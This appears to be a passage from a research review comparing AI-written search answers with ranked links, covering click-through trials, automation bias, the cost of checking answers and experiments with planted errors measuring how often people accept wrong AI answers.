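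Measuring calibration error also takes a lot of data. Each participant in that study rated 40 answers, too few to fill the bins, so the researchers calculated calibration error for whole groups. A group figure can hide individual errors. If two people give the same number of answers at 75% confidence, and one gets all of them right while the other gets half right, the pair looks perfectly calibrated.

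### Variety of claims and of beliefs

Claim diversity is the variety of claims a system shows people. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured it in *What and Whose Knowledge?* by asking each language model about each topic in 200 different wordings, using another model to split the responses into single claims, and grouping the claims that meant the same thing. The grouping has to be accurate, because software that treats "every ten years" and "once a decade" as different claims will make any source look more varied than it is.

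They then calculated Hill-Shannon diversity, a measure that ecologists use for species. If $p_i$ is the share of all claims that belong to group $i$, then

$$D = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Bigr)$$

The sum, with its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares, and its exponential is the effective number of claims. A source with ten equally common claims scores 10. A source in which one claim has a 91% share and nine others have 1% each scores about 1.65. A simple count would give 10 for both, although someone reading the second source would nearly always meet the same claim. Scores can also be compared as ratios, so a source that scores 20 is twice as varied as one that scores 10.

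A high score isn't necessarily good. Ten different vaccine intervals score 10 even if nine are wrong, so the researcher should also check the claims for accuracy.

Comparing samples of equal size can understate how much two sources differ in variety. Suppose source A makes 10 different claims and source B makes 1,000, and each source makes all its claims equally often. A sample of 100 claims from each will probably include all 10 of A's but only about 95 of B's. B will look about ten times as varied as A, when it is a hundred times as varied.

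The remedy is to compare samples with the same *coverage*, as Roswell, Dushoff and Winfree (2021) recommend for ecology. Coverage is the share of a source's whole output that belongs to kinds already in the sample, which differs from the share of kinds found. *A shortcut to sample coverage standardization in metabarcoding data provides new insights*, a study of insect diversity, gives the example of a community in which three common species make up 95% and 100 rare species make up the rest. A sample with one individual of each common species contains only 3 of the 103 species but has 95% coverage.

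Researchers can estimate coverage from the sample itself. If $s$ of the different claims turned up only once and $d$ turned up exactly twice in a sample of $n$, then

$$\text{coverage} = 1 - \frac{s}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{1+r}, \qquad \text{where } r = \frac{2d}{s\,(n-1)}$$

If many claims in a sample appear only once, that suggests many more remain unseen. When 20 claims in a sample of 100 appear once and 10 appear twice, coverage is about 80%. When only 2 claims in a second sample of 100 appear once and 1 appears twice, coverage is about 98%. The researcher would shrink the second sample at random until its coverage also fell to 80% before comparing the scores. A single claim from A has 10% coverage and a score of 1, while 100 claims from B have nearly 10% coverage and a score of about 93, so the ratio between the scores is close to the true ratio. Wright and colleagues could not always match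 coverage, because their sample of web pages often covered less than any of the models' samples. They therefore treat the lead they found for web search as a minimum.

To measure belief diversity, researchers ask people the same question before and after they search, and apply the same formula to the share of people who give each answer. They can't measure it from a system's output, because a ranked page might show ten different claims while nearly everyone opens the top link and believes that one. Suppose 100 people start out split 40, 30, 20 and 10 among four answers, for a score of about 3.6. If they are split 85, 5, 5 and 5 after reading an AI answer, the score falls to about 1.8.

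Belief diversity has halved, but whether this is a loss depends on which answer the 85 people chose. If they chose the correct one, they have learned something. Any search tool might make people's beliefs more alike, so a comparison group that used ranked results would show how much of the change comes from the written answer. The researcher should also report how many people share the most common wrong answer, because a shared error can swing a vote. For opinions on a scale from 1 to 7, comparing the standard deviation before and after gives a similar measure of the change in diversity.

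### What each kind of experiment can show

The simplest design is to show everyone the same text but tell only some of them that AI wrote it, as Li and Aral (2025) did in *Human Trust in AI Search*. Any difference between the groups must come from the label. But participants don't choose among sources, so this design can't show how a written answer compares with a list of links.

A researcher can isolate the effect of the interface by limiting both tools to the same set of documents. For instance, both could draw on the same 50 pages about adult vaccines, with one tool listing the pages and the other writing an answer from them. A difference in what people then believe comes from how each tool presents the material, including what the model leaves out. This setup is less realistic, because on the open web the two tools would often find different pages, as Xu and colleagues saw with AI Overviews.

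Experiments with live products keep that realism but don't separate the effects of the interface from those of the content. If people using ChatGPT do better than people using Google, the cause might be the conversational format, better sources or a more capable model. Li and Aral make this criticism of earlier experiments that assigned people to different systems. Such a comparison is still useful to a school choosing between the two products, but less useful to a designer who wants to know which feature to copy. Companies can also change a live product in the middle of a study, so Yazan and colleagues monitored Google's layout throughout theirs.

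Researchers can observe overreliance only when an answer is wrong, and good models give too few wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues first planned to use real questions that earlier chatbots had answered incorrectly, but newer models answered most of them correctly. They kept one of these questions and wrote five themselves. If the chatbot had been wrong 5% of the time, their 199 participants would have seen about 60 wrong answers in total. The researchers planted errors instead, so participants saw 597. They made the errors plausible by choosing the most common misleading answer from search results.

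A study in which half the answers are wrong has far more errors than normal, and participants who notice may become more careful than they would be at home. Its overreliance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept, is therefore more useful than its overall accuracy. If people accept 60% of planted errors and a real engine is wrong 5% of the time, they would form roughly three false beliefs per hundred answers, or more if they are less careful at home. Researchers should tell participants the correct answers at the end, especially on health.

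Researchers can use a browser extension to run experiments on people's own searches. The extension can hide AI Overviews from a random group and record what everyone does for weeks, as in the trial that Agarwal and Sen (2026) registered as *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*. The trial's main outcomes are clicks, scrolling and time, which don't measure what people came to believe. Researchers also usually can't tell whether the answers people found in their private searches were right. A short test on a few set questions at the end would help, as would a separate laboratory experiment with planted errors.

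### Other common mistakes

Asking people whether they were satisfied is easy, and satisfaction is worth measuring as a benefit in its own right, but it doesn't show whether the answers were accurate. The woman who read in an AI Overview that a flu vaccination lasts five years may have been delighted with such a quick, clear reply, even though it was wrong. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Liang and colleagues in which people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with ordinary Bing search, although they performed no better.

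Testing only questions that the engine gets right makes the most trusting reader look best. On the 80 questions it answered correctly, Ana scores 100% and Dev 75%, and any design that increased agreement would seem to be an improvement. On the 20 it got wrong, Ana scores 0% and Dev 100%, and a study that used only those would favour whichever design made people most suspicious.

Researchers often treat a difference that is not statistically significant as proof that two designs are equally good. Suppose 200 people use each design, each person sees one wrong answer, and exactly half of each group accepts it. The observed difference is zero, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of one design to 10 points in favour of the other, so either could be considerably safer. To claim equivalence, researchers should decide beforehand what difference would be too small to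 matter, then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. For a margin of 5 points, this example would need about 770 people in each group, even if the observed difference were zero.

Researchers can also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses, that there is a difference and that there is none. Steyvers and colleagues used one to test whether long explanations helped people tell right AI answers from wrong ones better than a bare statement of the model's confidence did. The Bayes factor was 0.23, so the data were about four times as probable if the explanations made no difference as if they did. By the usual standard this is moderate evidence of no effect, whereas a non-significant result alone might only mean that the study was too small.

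## How often people check an answer

In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen describe a browser-extension trial with 1,065 US adults who searched with Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. They had registered the trial in January 2026 with a target of about 1,500 participants. They randomly assigned people to three groups for two weeks. Google stayed the same for 396 people, and 295 were sent to AI Mode for every search. For the other 374, the extension removed any AI Overview and moved the links up to fill the gap, so that the page looked normal. Afterwards, more than 95% of people in the normal and overview-free groups had noticed no change or weren't sure.

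### What AI answers do to clicks

The extension also recorded when Google would have shown an overview to someone in the overview-free group. The researchers could therefore compare searches that brought up an overview with searches that would have done so. These made up about 41% of all searches. PPC Land gives the results from the latest revision of the paper, dated June 2026:

| On searches that trigger an AI Overview | Overview hidden | Overview shown | Effect of showing it |
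|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites, per search | 0.62 | 0.37 | 39.8% fewer |
| Searches with no such click | 54% | 73% | 34.5% more |

The clicks in the table are on unpaid links, and both percentages are relative to the page without an overview. Hiding the overviews raised clicks by about two thirds relative to the normal Google page. The April version of the paper reported a 38% fall in clicks.

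The overviews probably caused the difference. The two groups clicked about equally often on searches that triggered no overview. When the researchers switched people's assignments after the two weeks, clicks fell among people who began to see overviews and rose among those who stopped seeing them, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*.

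People searched about equally often with and without overviews. In the April data, people who saw overviews clicked through to outside sites from searches of this kind an average of 16 times in two weeks, and hiding the overviews added seven to eight clicks. But even without an overview, people opened no outside site in more than half of these searches.

Nearly all of the effect came from overviews at the very top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. In the April data, an overview at the top cut clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, while one lower down made no difference. But Google chose the positions, and it may put overviews lower on searches where people were going to click anyway. Only an experiment that varied the position at random could show whether moving the answer down would restore the clicks.

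PPC Land reports a clear fall in clicks on searches for information, which made up 71% of the total, but no detectable fall when people were looking for a particular site or wanted to buy something. The samples for those two types of search were smaller, so the estimates are rougher. The fall was larger among people over 37 and among those who had said beforehand that they were comfortable with AI tools. People who trusted AI information more did not differ reliably from the rest.

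Search Engine Journal reports that visits to websites were of similar quality in the groups with and without overviews. In both groups, about four in ten clicks that opened in the same tab led back to the results page, about 18% of visits ended within ten seconds without any interaction, and people spent similar amounts of time on the sites. Google's Liz Reid has said that overviews reduce "bounce clicks", in which someone opens a page and promptly leaves, which would make the lost clicks harmless. If so, the extra visits in the group without overviews should have been shorter and led back to the results page more often.

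This counts against the idea that overviews remove mostly worthless visits, but the comparison is less sensitive than it looks. Only about 40% of the clicks in the group without overviews are ones that an overview would have prevented. If 28% of those had been quick exits, against 18% of the rest, the group's overall quick-exit rate would have risen by only four points.

Overviews did not make people happier with Google either. Both groups gave it about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, information quality and how easy the information was to find. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, concludes that users gain nothing measurable in return for the visits publishers lose. That fits the survey results, but people were rating Google as a whole after two weeks, and most hadn't noticed that anything was missing. Saving a few minutes on some searches might not have changed their ratings.

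### A second trial and a month of browsing records

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, 0.36 times per search against 0.53 in the normal group across all searches. They also rated satisfaction and information quality more than a point lower, and many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. Agarwal and Sen treat these results as exploratory because the people who stayed were probably the ones who minded AI Mode least. The extension also forced AI Mode on people who only wanted to reach a particular website, so the ratings don't reliably show how people feel about AI Mode when they choose it.

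*AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience* (Wang, Gleason and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial with 1,100 people. Removing Google's AI features raised the share of searches that led to an outside site by 8.8 percentage points, and giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points, according to Lazuk's summary, *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (2026). The AI Mode period lasted a week, according to *Studie*, a German article on the trial (Dobler, 2026).

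The 8.8-point figure is close to the April result from Agarwal and Sen, where hiding overviews raised the same share by 10 points across all searches. The results for AI Mode differ more, at 18.8 points against 10. This may be partly because Agarwal and Sen counted a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so each "search" was more likely to include a click.

Wang and colleagues also found that people in AI Mode trusted the information on Google less. These people opened fewer outside pages through Google, even though lower trust gave them more reason to check the answers. They complained that sources were less varied and that particular sites were hard to reach. Their use of rival search engines rose by 11.2 points. Some of them may have been checking answers, but some were surely trying to get the old results page back.

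Before either trial, Pew Research Center had collected browsing records from 900 US adults for March 2025. According to Pew's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, they clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and on 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

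Records like these can't show that the summaries were responsible, because Google writes summaries mainly for questions and long queries, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Google disputed the findings, citing a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset". Pew's researchers later tested part of that objection. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) controlled for the length and form of each query and for each person's own habits. For a short keyword query, the odds of a click were still only about half as high when a summary appeared. The paper makes no causal claim, but the randomised trials have since found effects in the same direction.

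The click rate fell by 47% in Pew's records, from 15% to 8%, and by 39.8% in the trial by Agarwal and Sen. The levels differ much more. In the trial, people without an overview clicked in 46% of the searches that would have triggered one, compared with Pew's 15%. Pew inferred clicks by comparing the next address a person visited with search results gathered in April for searches made in March. It would have missed a click on any page that had dropped out of the results by then. The relative change is therefore a better guide than either level.

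Wikipedia's traffic offers a rougher comparison. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English articles with their counterparts in other languages, where overviews had presumably not yet had an effect. Xu and colleagues estimated that the English articles lost about 15% of their visits. This figure includes visits that never involved an overview, so it should be smaller than the fall per search.

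All of these records predate Google's redesign of May 2026, and both browser trials took place when most overviews still opened as short extracts. Agarwal and Sen studied only desktop computers. Radsch suspects that the losses are greater on phones, which is plausible given the smaller screen.

### How many of the clicks were checks

With ranked results, people often had to open a page to get an answer at all, so a 39.8% fall in clicks does not mean that checking fell by the same amount. A woman who once found the tetanus interval on a health agency's page and now reads it in an AI Overview did not check the answer either time, but she no longer reads it at the source.

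Fewer clicks can also mean that a page has served people well. Search engineers call it *good abandonment* when someone finds what they need on the results page and leaves. *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026) describes a ranking change that improved the click figures while predicted good abandonment declined, and another experiment in which the reverse happened. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), an analysis of a trial of AI answers in The Washington Post's own search tool, notes that a reader may click to verify the answer or to fill a gap in it, and that a reader who doesn't click may be satisfied or may have lost interest.

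In the records, people opened no outside site in 73% of searches with an AI Overview, so they could have checked the answer on a page reached from that search at most 27% of the time. Even without opening a site, they could have compared the overview with the snippets below it or run another search.

Almost no one who reads a Google overview opens the links supplied for checking it. In a later summary of their results, Agarwal and Sen report that links inside the overviews accounted for about 8% of clicks. At 0.37 clicks per search, that is about three clicks per hundred searches. Pew found one per hundred visits, but counted only the first three links in each summary.

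Skipping a check can be reasonable, because most answers are right and many questions hardly matter. Field records can't distinguish a reader who sensibly skips a check from one who believes a false answer, because nobody knows which of the answers were wrong.

### When the answer is wrong and the web is a click away

Yazan and colleagues knew which of their chatbot's answers contained errors because they had planted them. In their experiment, searching the web did not predict higher accuracy, but consulting a different AI system did.

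A correlation of this kind can't show that web searches are useless as checks, because the participants decided for themselves when to search. Suppose that without searching, people would get 70% of easy questions right and 40% of hard ones, and that they search only when a question is hard. If searching raises their accuracy on hard questions to 70%, they will be equally accurate whether or not they searched. The correlation between searching and accuracy will be zero, even though searching improved accuracy on the hard questions by 30 percentage points.

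The advantage of a second AI could be misleading for a similar reason. People who think of asking another model may know more about how chatbots fail, and might have caught more errors anyway. To find out which check works, researchers would have to assign people at random to use a second AI, a web search or neither.

The planted errors came from search results, so a participant who searched the web had a good chance of finding the same mistake again. A second AI was less likely to repeat it, because it had been hard to find questions that newer models got wrong. In Goldman's terms, the second AI was a largely independent witness, unlike the web.

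The second AI may be less independent of the first outside the laboratory, because different companies' models learn from much of the same text and often retrieve the same pages. If a second model repeats the first one's mistakes half the time, asking it can expose at most half of them. A second AI also doesn't help a reader who takes its agreement as proof. The experiment is good evidence that people rarely use a chatbot's links even when half its answers are wrong, but much weaker evidence about where they should look instead.

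### Why people stop looking

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before it arose with search engines. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students watch gauges and respond to certain events in a simulated flying task. Some students had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and told them what to do. The aid was occasionally wrong, but the students knew the gauges were always right.

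Students who relied on the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to report, while students without an aid missed about 3% of the same events. Skitka and colleagues called these misses *errors of omission*. Students also made *errors of commission*, following the aid's recommendation about 65% of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

Both errors have close parallels in search. A man with a weakened immune system makes an error of omission if he reads an overview of adult vaccines that doesn't mention his condition, and so never thinks to ask whether some of them are unsafe for him. He makes an error of commission if he believes the overview's claim that a flu vaccination lasts five years, although a snippet lower on the page recommends one every year.

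The percentages don't apply to people looking things up online. The students had several things to watch at once, while someone who looks up a vaccine may be doing nothing else. The students also had an infallible source in front of them, which the web can't offer. That makes their errors of commission more striking, because they could have avoided every one by glancing at that source.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a review of this research, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argued that people have limited attention and move it away from whatever a machine seems to be handling well. This is usually sensible, and each correct result from the machine strengthens the habit. The bias appears in experts as well as beginners, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent it.

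Attention also helps to explain why a check can fail. Parasuraman and Manzey discuss people who looked at information that contradicted an aid but followed the aid anyway, because they hadn't taken the information in. Similarly, someone might open the page behind an AI Overview, see a health agency's logo and the word "tetanus", and close it satisfied. A browser log would record that visit as a check. The position effects that Agarwal and Sen found fit this account, since people notice an answer at the top of the page before they notice any source, although those effects did not come from random assignment.

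### What a check costs

Effort offers a simpler explanation. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is wrong, $d$ the chance that a check would reveal the error, $L$ the harm from believing the wrong answer, and $k$ the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times L > k$$

Suppose 5% of answers are wrong, a check catches 60% of errors, and each check takes two minutes. A check then has, on average, a 3% chance of preventing a mistake, so it is worthwhile only if the mistake would cause the reader more than about 67 minutes of trouble. A wrong interval between tetanus boosters could easily cause that much trouble, but a wrong age for a film star could not, so checking every fact of the second kind would waste a great deal of time.

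As answer engines improve, checking becomes harder to justify. If only 1% of answers are wrong, a mistake has to waste more than five and a half hours for checking to be worthwhile. People who respond sensibly to better answers will check less and accept a larger share of the remaining errors, so a decline in checking does not always mean that readers have become careless.

Readers have to guess $p$ from experience, which misleads them because they don't notice every error. Someone who reads a hundred answers, five of them wrong, and notices only one of the errors will conclude that the engine is wrong 1% of the time. They then check as though the threshold were five and a half hours instead of 67 minutes. Because they check less, they notice even fewer errors, and the engine seems even more reliable.

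A reader who checks an answer also does all the work but gets only part of the benefit. A woman who discovers that an overview has the wrong flu interval can warn her family, tell her doctor or report the error to Google. Everyone who would have read the same answer benefits, but she has no reason to consider them when she decides whether to spend two minutes checking. The more people read an answer, the wider the gap between her benefit and the total benefit.

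If people skip checks because checking takes too long, a link that opens at the exact passage should help. But if they look at the source without taking it in, the link may lead to more visits and few corrections. The example of the students who had the gauges in front of them suggests that making checks easy is not enough by itself.

### Ranked results were not much of a check either

People who don't get an AI answer still defer to Google's ranking. When Agarwal and Sen hid overviews from the top of the page, the largest share of the recovered clicks went to the first link, whose clicks rose from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. Much of the traffic that publishers lost to overviews had therefore depended on which link Google put first.

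*In Google We Trust* (2007), by Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, shows how strong that dependence can be. They tracked students' eye movements as they read Google results, and secretly reversed the order for some students so that the best match came last. These students still favoured the links near the top, even when the extracts beneath them were less relevant. They examined the pages more closely than students who saw the normal order, which suggests they sensed something was wrong, but they found the right answer less often.

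Searching can even leave people worse informed. In *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase Its Perceived Veracity* (2024), Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues asked people to judge recent news articles, some of them false. In one experiment, they encouraged a randomly chosen half to search online first, and that half was about 19% more likely to rate a false article as true. The random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than the correlation from Yazan and colleagues. The effect appeared across five experiments, mainly among people whose searches returned low-quality sites.

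Aslett and colleagues explain this with *data voids*, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A new false story is often in a void because other sites can repeat it before fact-checkers have time to respond. People who pasted its headline into a search engine were especially likely to find copies of it. Searching works better for vaccine schedules, which health agencies have written about for decades, but the wording of the search still matters. Someone who doubts that a flu vaccination lasts five years will probably learn more by searching for "how long does a flu vaccination last" than by searching for the claim itself.

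## Accuracy when the answer is right and when it is wrong

The wording of a search also determined who got the wrong answer in an experiment that compared a language model with a list of links. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked 90 Americans to imagine that they ran a city delivery service and needed vehicles. In each of five tasks, they chose between two SUVs, and the correct choice was the one with more cargo space for its length when the back seats were folded down.

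The researchers randomly assigned people to one of two search tools. One returned links from Bing. The other sent each query to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, which replied in a few sentences without links and could not refer back to earlier questions. The experiment took place in spring 2023, before researchers could build such a tool with web sources. In the first four tasks, people compared popular cars that the model handled well. The fifth task was the same for everyone and included the 2020 Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the seats up, which made it seem to have less room than the other car when it actually had more.

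| | Links | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 3.4 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
| Queries per task | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| Correct on the four easy tasks | 92.3% | 95.3% |
| Correct on the 4Runner task | 93% | 47% |
| Rating of the experience, out of 5 | 3.10 | 4.41 |

On the easy tasks, people using the model took half as long as those using links and were three points more accurate, a difference that could easily be chance. On the 4Runner task they were 46 points less accurate, which can't easily be explained by chance. Both groups' accuracy figures for that task are rough, with 95% confidence intervals of 76% to 98% for links and 34% to 61% for the model. Both groups rated their results similarly high for reliability, so the people the model misled apparently didn't notice.

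### Who escaped the error

It is tempting to read the 47% as the share of people who caught the mistake. In fact nobody caught it, as a breakdown of the 51 people who used the model makes clear:

| Queries sent on the 4Runner task | People | Got a wrong answer from the model | Chose the wrong car |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 30 | 23 | 23 |
| Two | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Four or more | 11 | 0 | 0 |

All 27 people who saw a wrong answer followed it, an overreliance rate of 100%. The other 24 saw a right answer and followed it.

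Whether people got the right answer depended on what they typed. Most of the 23 who got a wrong answer after one query had pasted in the whole question, while most of the seven who got the right one after one query had put the question in their own words. People who sent four or more queries could ask for one measurement of one car at a time, and the model answered all of them correctly, so they avoided the mistake without being aware of it. Nobody who saw a wrong answer rephrased the query or asked again about either car. More people asked again in a second experiment, where the tool coloured doubtful figures.

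People chose how many queries to send, so the more careful ones may have sent more. That hardly matters here, because the researchers had set the model to give the same reply to the same query, so anyone who typed the shorter queries would have seen the right figures. Newer models make different mistakes, so splitting a question may help less with them.

The test also favored the links. The researchers chose the last task because the model tended to fail it, and they included no task where the top links were wrong. The 46-point gap therefore applies only to cases where the model is wrong and the top links are right.

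### When a direct answer pays

Suppose a share $e$ of someone's questions resemble the 4Runner task and the rest resemble the easy ones. The two tools are equally accurate overall when

$$0.953(1-e) + 0.47e = 0.923(1-e) + 0.93e$$

This simplifies to $0.03(1-e) = 0.46e$, so $e$ is about 6%. The written answer is slightly more accurate on average if fewer than 6% of the questions are hard for the model, and the links are more accurate if more than 6% are.

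The 6% is only an illustration, because it depends on a three-point lead on easy tasks that may not exist. If the true lead is zero, links give better accuracy overall as soon as any questions are hard. If it is six points, the break-even share of hard questions rises to about 12%. The data on hard questions also come from a single car and an AI model from 2023. Some hard questions still get correct answers. The model misled 27 of 51 people on the 4Runner task, so if 6% of questions are hard, only about 3% of all answers are wrong, plus any errors on the easy ones.

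Accuracy isn't the only consideration, because the model also saved 1.8 minutes per task. Let $L$ be the cost of a wrong choice, in minutes of trouble. A direct answer pays when

$$\text{time saved} > (\text{accuracy with links} - \text{accuracy with the answer}) \times L$$

If 10% of questions are hard, people answer 92.4% correctly with links and 90.5% with the model. The gap is 1.9 points, so the model is the better choice unless people would lose more than about 95 minutes to a mistake. If 20% are hard, the gap grows to 6.8 points and that threshold falls to about 26 minutes. Someone actually buying a delivery vehicle would lose far more than that by choosing badly, and should use the links.

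As $L$ grows, the time saved matters less, so the reader should use whichever tool is more often right, which may not be the links. If the written answer is more accurate, the right-hand side is negative and the answer is the better choice however serious a mistake would be.

### Showing the answer and the sources together

A designer could avoid the choice by showing both. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* with 80 crowdworkers, who judged whether claims were true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw only the claims. A second also saw ten Wikipedia passages, and a third instead saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote from those passages. A fourth saw both the passages and the explanation, and a fifth saw two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that the claim was true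 and the other that it was false. All the help came from the same documents, so only the presentation differed.

| What people saw with the claim | Correct when ChatGPT's explanation was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for and against | 73% | 56% |

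ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. Overall, people got 74% right with its explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim, and 73% right with the passages, taking 2.5 minutes. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

The same break-even calculation puts the tie at about 30% wrong explanations, compared with about 3% wrong answers in the SUV example. The main reason is that the passages helped people much less than the links had. When ChatGPT was wrong, people with passages were right only 54% of the time, whereas people with links got the 4Runner task right 93% of the time. The claims were deliberately tricky, and for nearly a fifth of them the ten passages lacked some of the evidence. A designer therefore needs to know both how often the engine is wrong and how well readers do with the list on the questions it gets wrong.

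Showing both the explanation and the passages took 2.7 minutes per claim, so it saved no time over the passages alone. Accuracy was 8 points higher than with the passages alone when ChatGPT was right and 11 points lower when it was wrong. If those figures are accurate, showing both gives better overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 42% of explanations are wrong. Si and colleagues call the combination redundant because it was not reliably better than the passages. With only 16 people in each group, both conclusions are uncertain. The combination looks most useful for questions where accuracy matters and the reader can spare a couple of minutes.

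The paired explanations did worse overall than a single explanation. They gained 21 points when ChatGPT's usual answer was wrong, but lost 14 when it was right, which was much more common.

Of the people who rejected a wrong explanation without seeing the passages, 41% did so because ChatGPT had contradicted itself. One explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it. Readers will presumably get that clue less often from better models.

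### Newer tools and other tasks

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) used a much newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, and many more people. Its 917 participants each answered nine questions from short videos about the Louvre robbery of 2025, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, and others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. For one group, the assistant was helpful for the first six questions and then gave plausible false answers to the last three.

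The researchers recorded whether people had watched the part of the video that contained the answer. For the longer videos, which ran from one to five minutes, the approximate shares of correct answers were:

| | No assistant | Helpful assistant | Deceiving assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched the relevant part | 86% | 93% | 81% |
| Did not watch it | 50% | 85% | 17% |

People were not randomly assigned to the rows. They chose whether to watch, and the diligent ones probably watched more. But access to the assistant was randomised, and it changed how people worked. People without the assistant watched the relevant part before 75% of their answers, while those with it gave 42% of their answers after asking only the assistant. Once the assistant began to deceive them, people went from checking 8% of their answers against the video after asking to checking 16% for short videos, and from 10%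 to 14% for long ones. So some people grew suspicious, but most did not, and average confidence stayed near 4.5 out of 5 in every group.

Results were more even when people looked for health services. Simmich (2025), in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models*, asked 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to find services and benefits for people in invented cases, such as a wheelchair user who couldn't afford to travel to job interviews. Half used Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web before it answers, and half used Google without AI Overviews. The Copilot group scored 68.2% and the Google group scored 65.9%.

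Copilot users did clearly better than Google users on two of the eight tasks. In one, 84% of Copilot users named the right service for an aged-care application, compared with 58% of Google users. In the other, Copilot users listed an average of 4.7 of the six conditions for a travel benefit, compared with 3.4 for Google users. There was no clear difference on the other six tasks, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a substantial one. On one of them, 64% of Copilot users and 79% of Google users gave a correct helpline number, and even that gap might be due to chance.

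The scoring may have favored Copilot users, because participants earned points for correct information and lost none for mistakes, and Copilot users wrote answers more than twice as long. But Copilot had scored only 58.2% in Simmich's trials, when he pasted in the questions unchanged. Its users may have added ten points by checking its sources or asking better questions, which would make them quite unlike the SUV buyers. Microsoft may also have improved Copilot in the two months between those trials and the participants' test.

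### How often answers are wrong in 2026

GPT-3.5 is a poor guide to today's error rates, which vary greatly with the kind of question. The start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews on 4,326 short factual questions for The New York Times. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to a newer model, according to the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* Google objected that the question set contained errors and didn't resemble real searches. On trending searches, Xu and colleagues found that 4.1% of the separate claims in AI Overviews conflicted with the pages they cited. The share of overviews with at least one such conflict may be higher, because each makes several claims, and a claim that matches its cited page can still be wrong.

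For health questions, the measured accuracy depends heavily on how strict the check is. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and had a language model grade the AI Overviews against criteria that doctors had written. Of the overviews, 93.4% passed a general check for factual errors. For 2,065 of the questions, the doctors had also named a particular inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of those overviews made it. So did 28% of the overviews that had passed the general check. The doctors presumably named errors they thought likely, so 22.2% is not the error rate for all health questions. The questions in the study were also longer than ordinary searches, averaging 44 words.

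Most of the faults were omissions. The overviews earned 21.6% of the points for completeness, and missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost. Short answers can't cover everything a doctor would like, so the low completeness score looks worse than it is.

Chatbots do worst on false stories in the news. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 leading chatbots on ten falsehoods already spreading online, and they repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time. Broader tests of news answers suggest improvement. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters judged chatbots' answers about current affairs. The EBU reports that in the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant fault, down from 51% in an earlier BBC study.

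### A trivial, a medical and a contested question

An AI Overview said Bob Marley's house became a museum in 1987, but the museum opened in 1986. Suppose such answers are wrong 9% of the time and save a minute over a list of links, which would always give the right year. The AI answer is then the better choice unless a mistake would lose the reader more than about 11 minutes. A wrong year does a curious fan no harm, but someone who had it put on a commemorative plaque would need a new plaque, so even here the right tool depends on the reader as well as the question.

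Suppose a woman starts a drug that can reach toxic levels within days and asks how often she needs a blood test. "Every two weeks" is one of the harmful replies that the doctors had warned against. If a written answer is even one percentage point less accurate than a good source, and a mistake means a week in hospital, she can expect to lose about 100 minutes by relying on it and save two or three. She should use whichever source is most often right, probably the official leaflet or a pharmacist. A ranked list is useful if it leads her to that source. Agnoli and colleagues found that Google's ordinary results favoured government and academic health sites more than its overviews did.

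Emergencies are an exception among medical questions. For 413 questions that called for a referral to urgent care, 94.9% of overviews gave one with the right urgency. A man with chest pain gains more from quickly reading one line that tells him to call an ambulance than from comparing five hospital websites. Errors in the other 5% of overviews could still be fatal.

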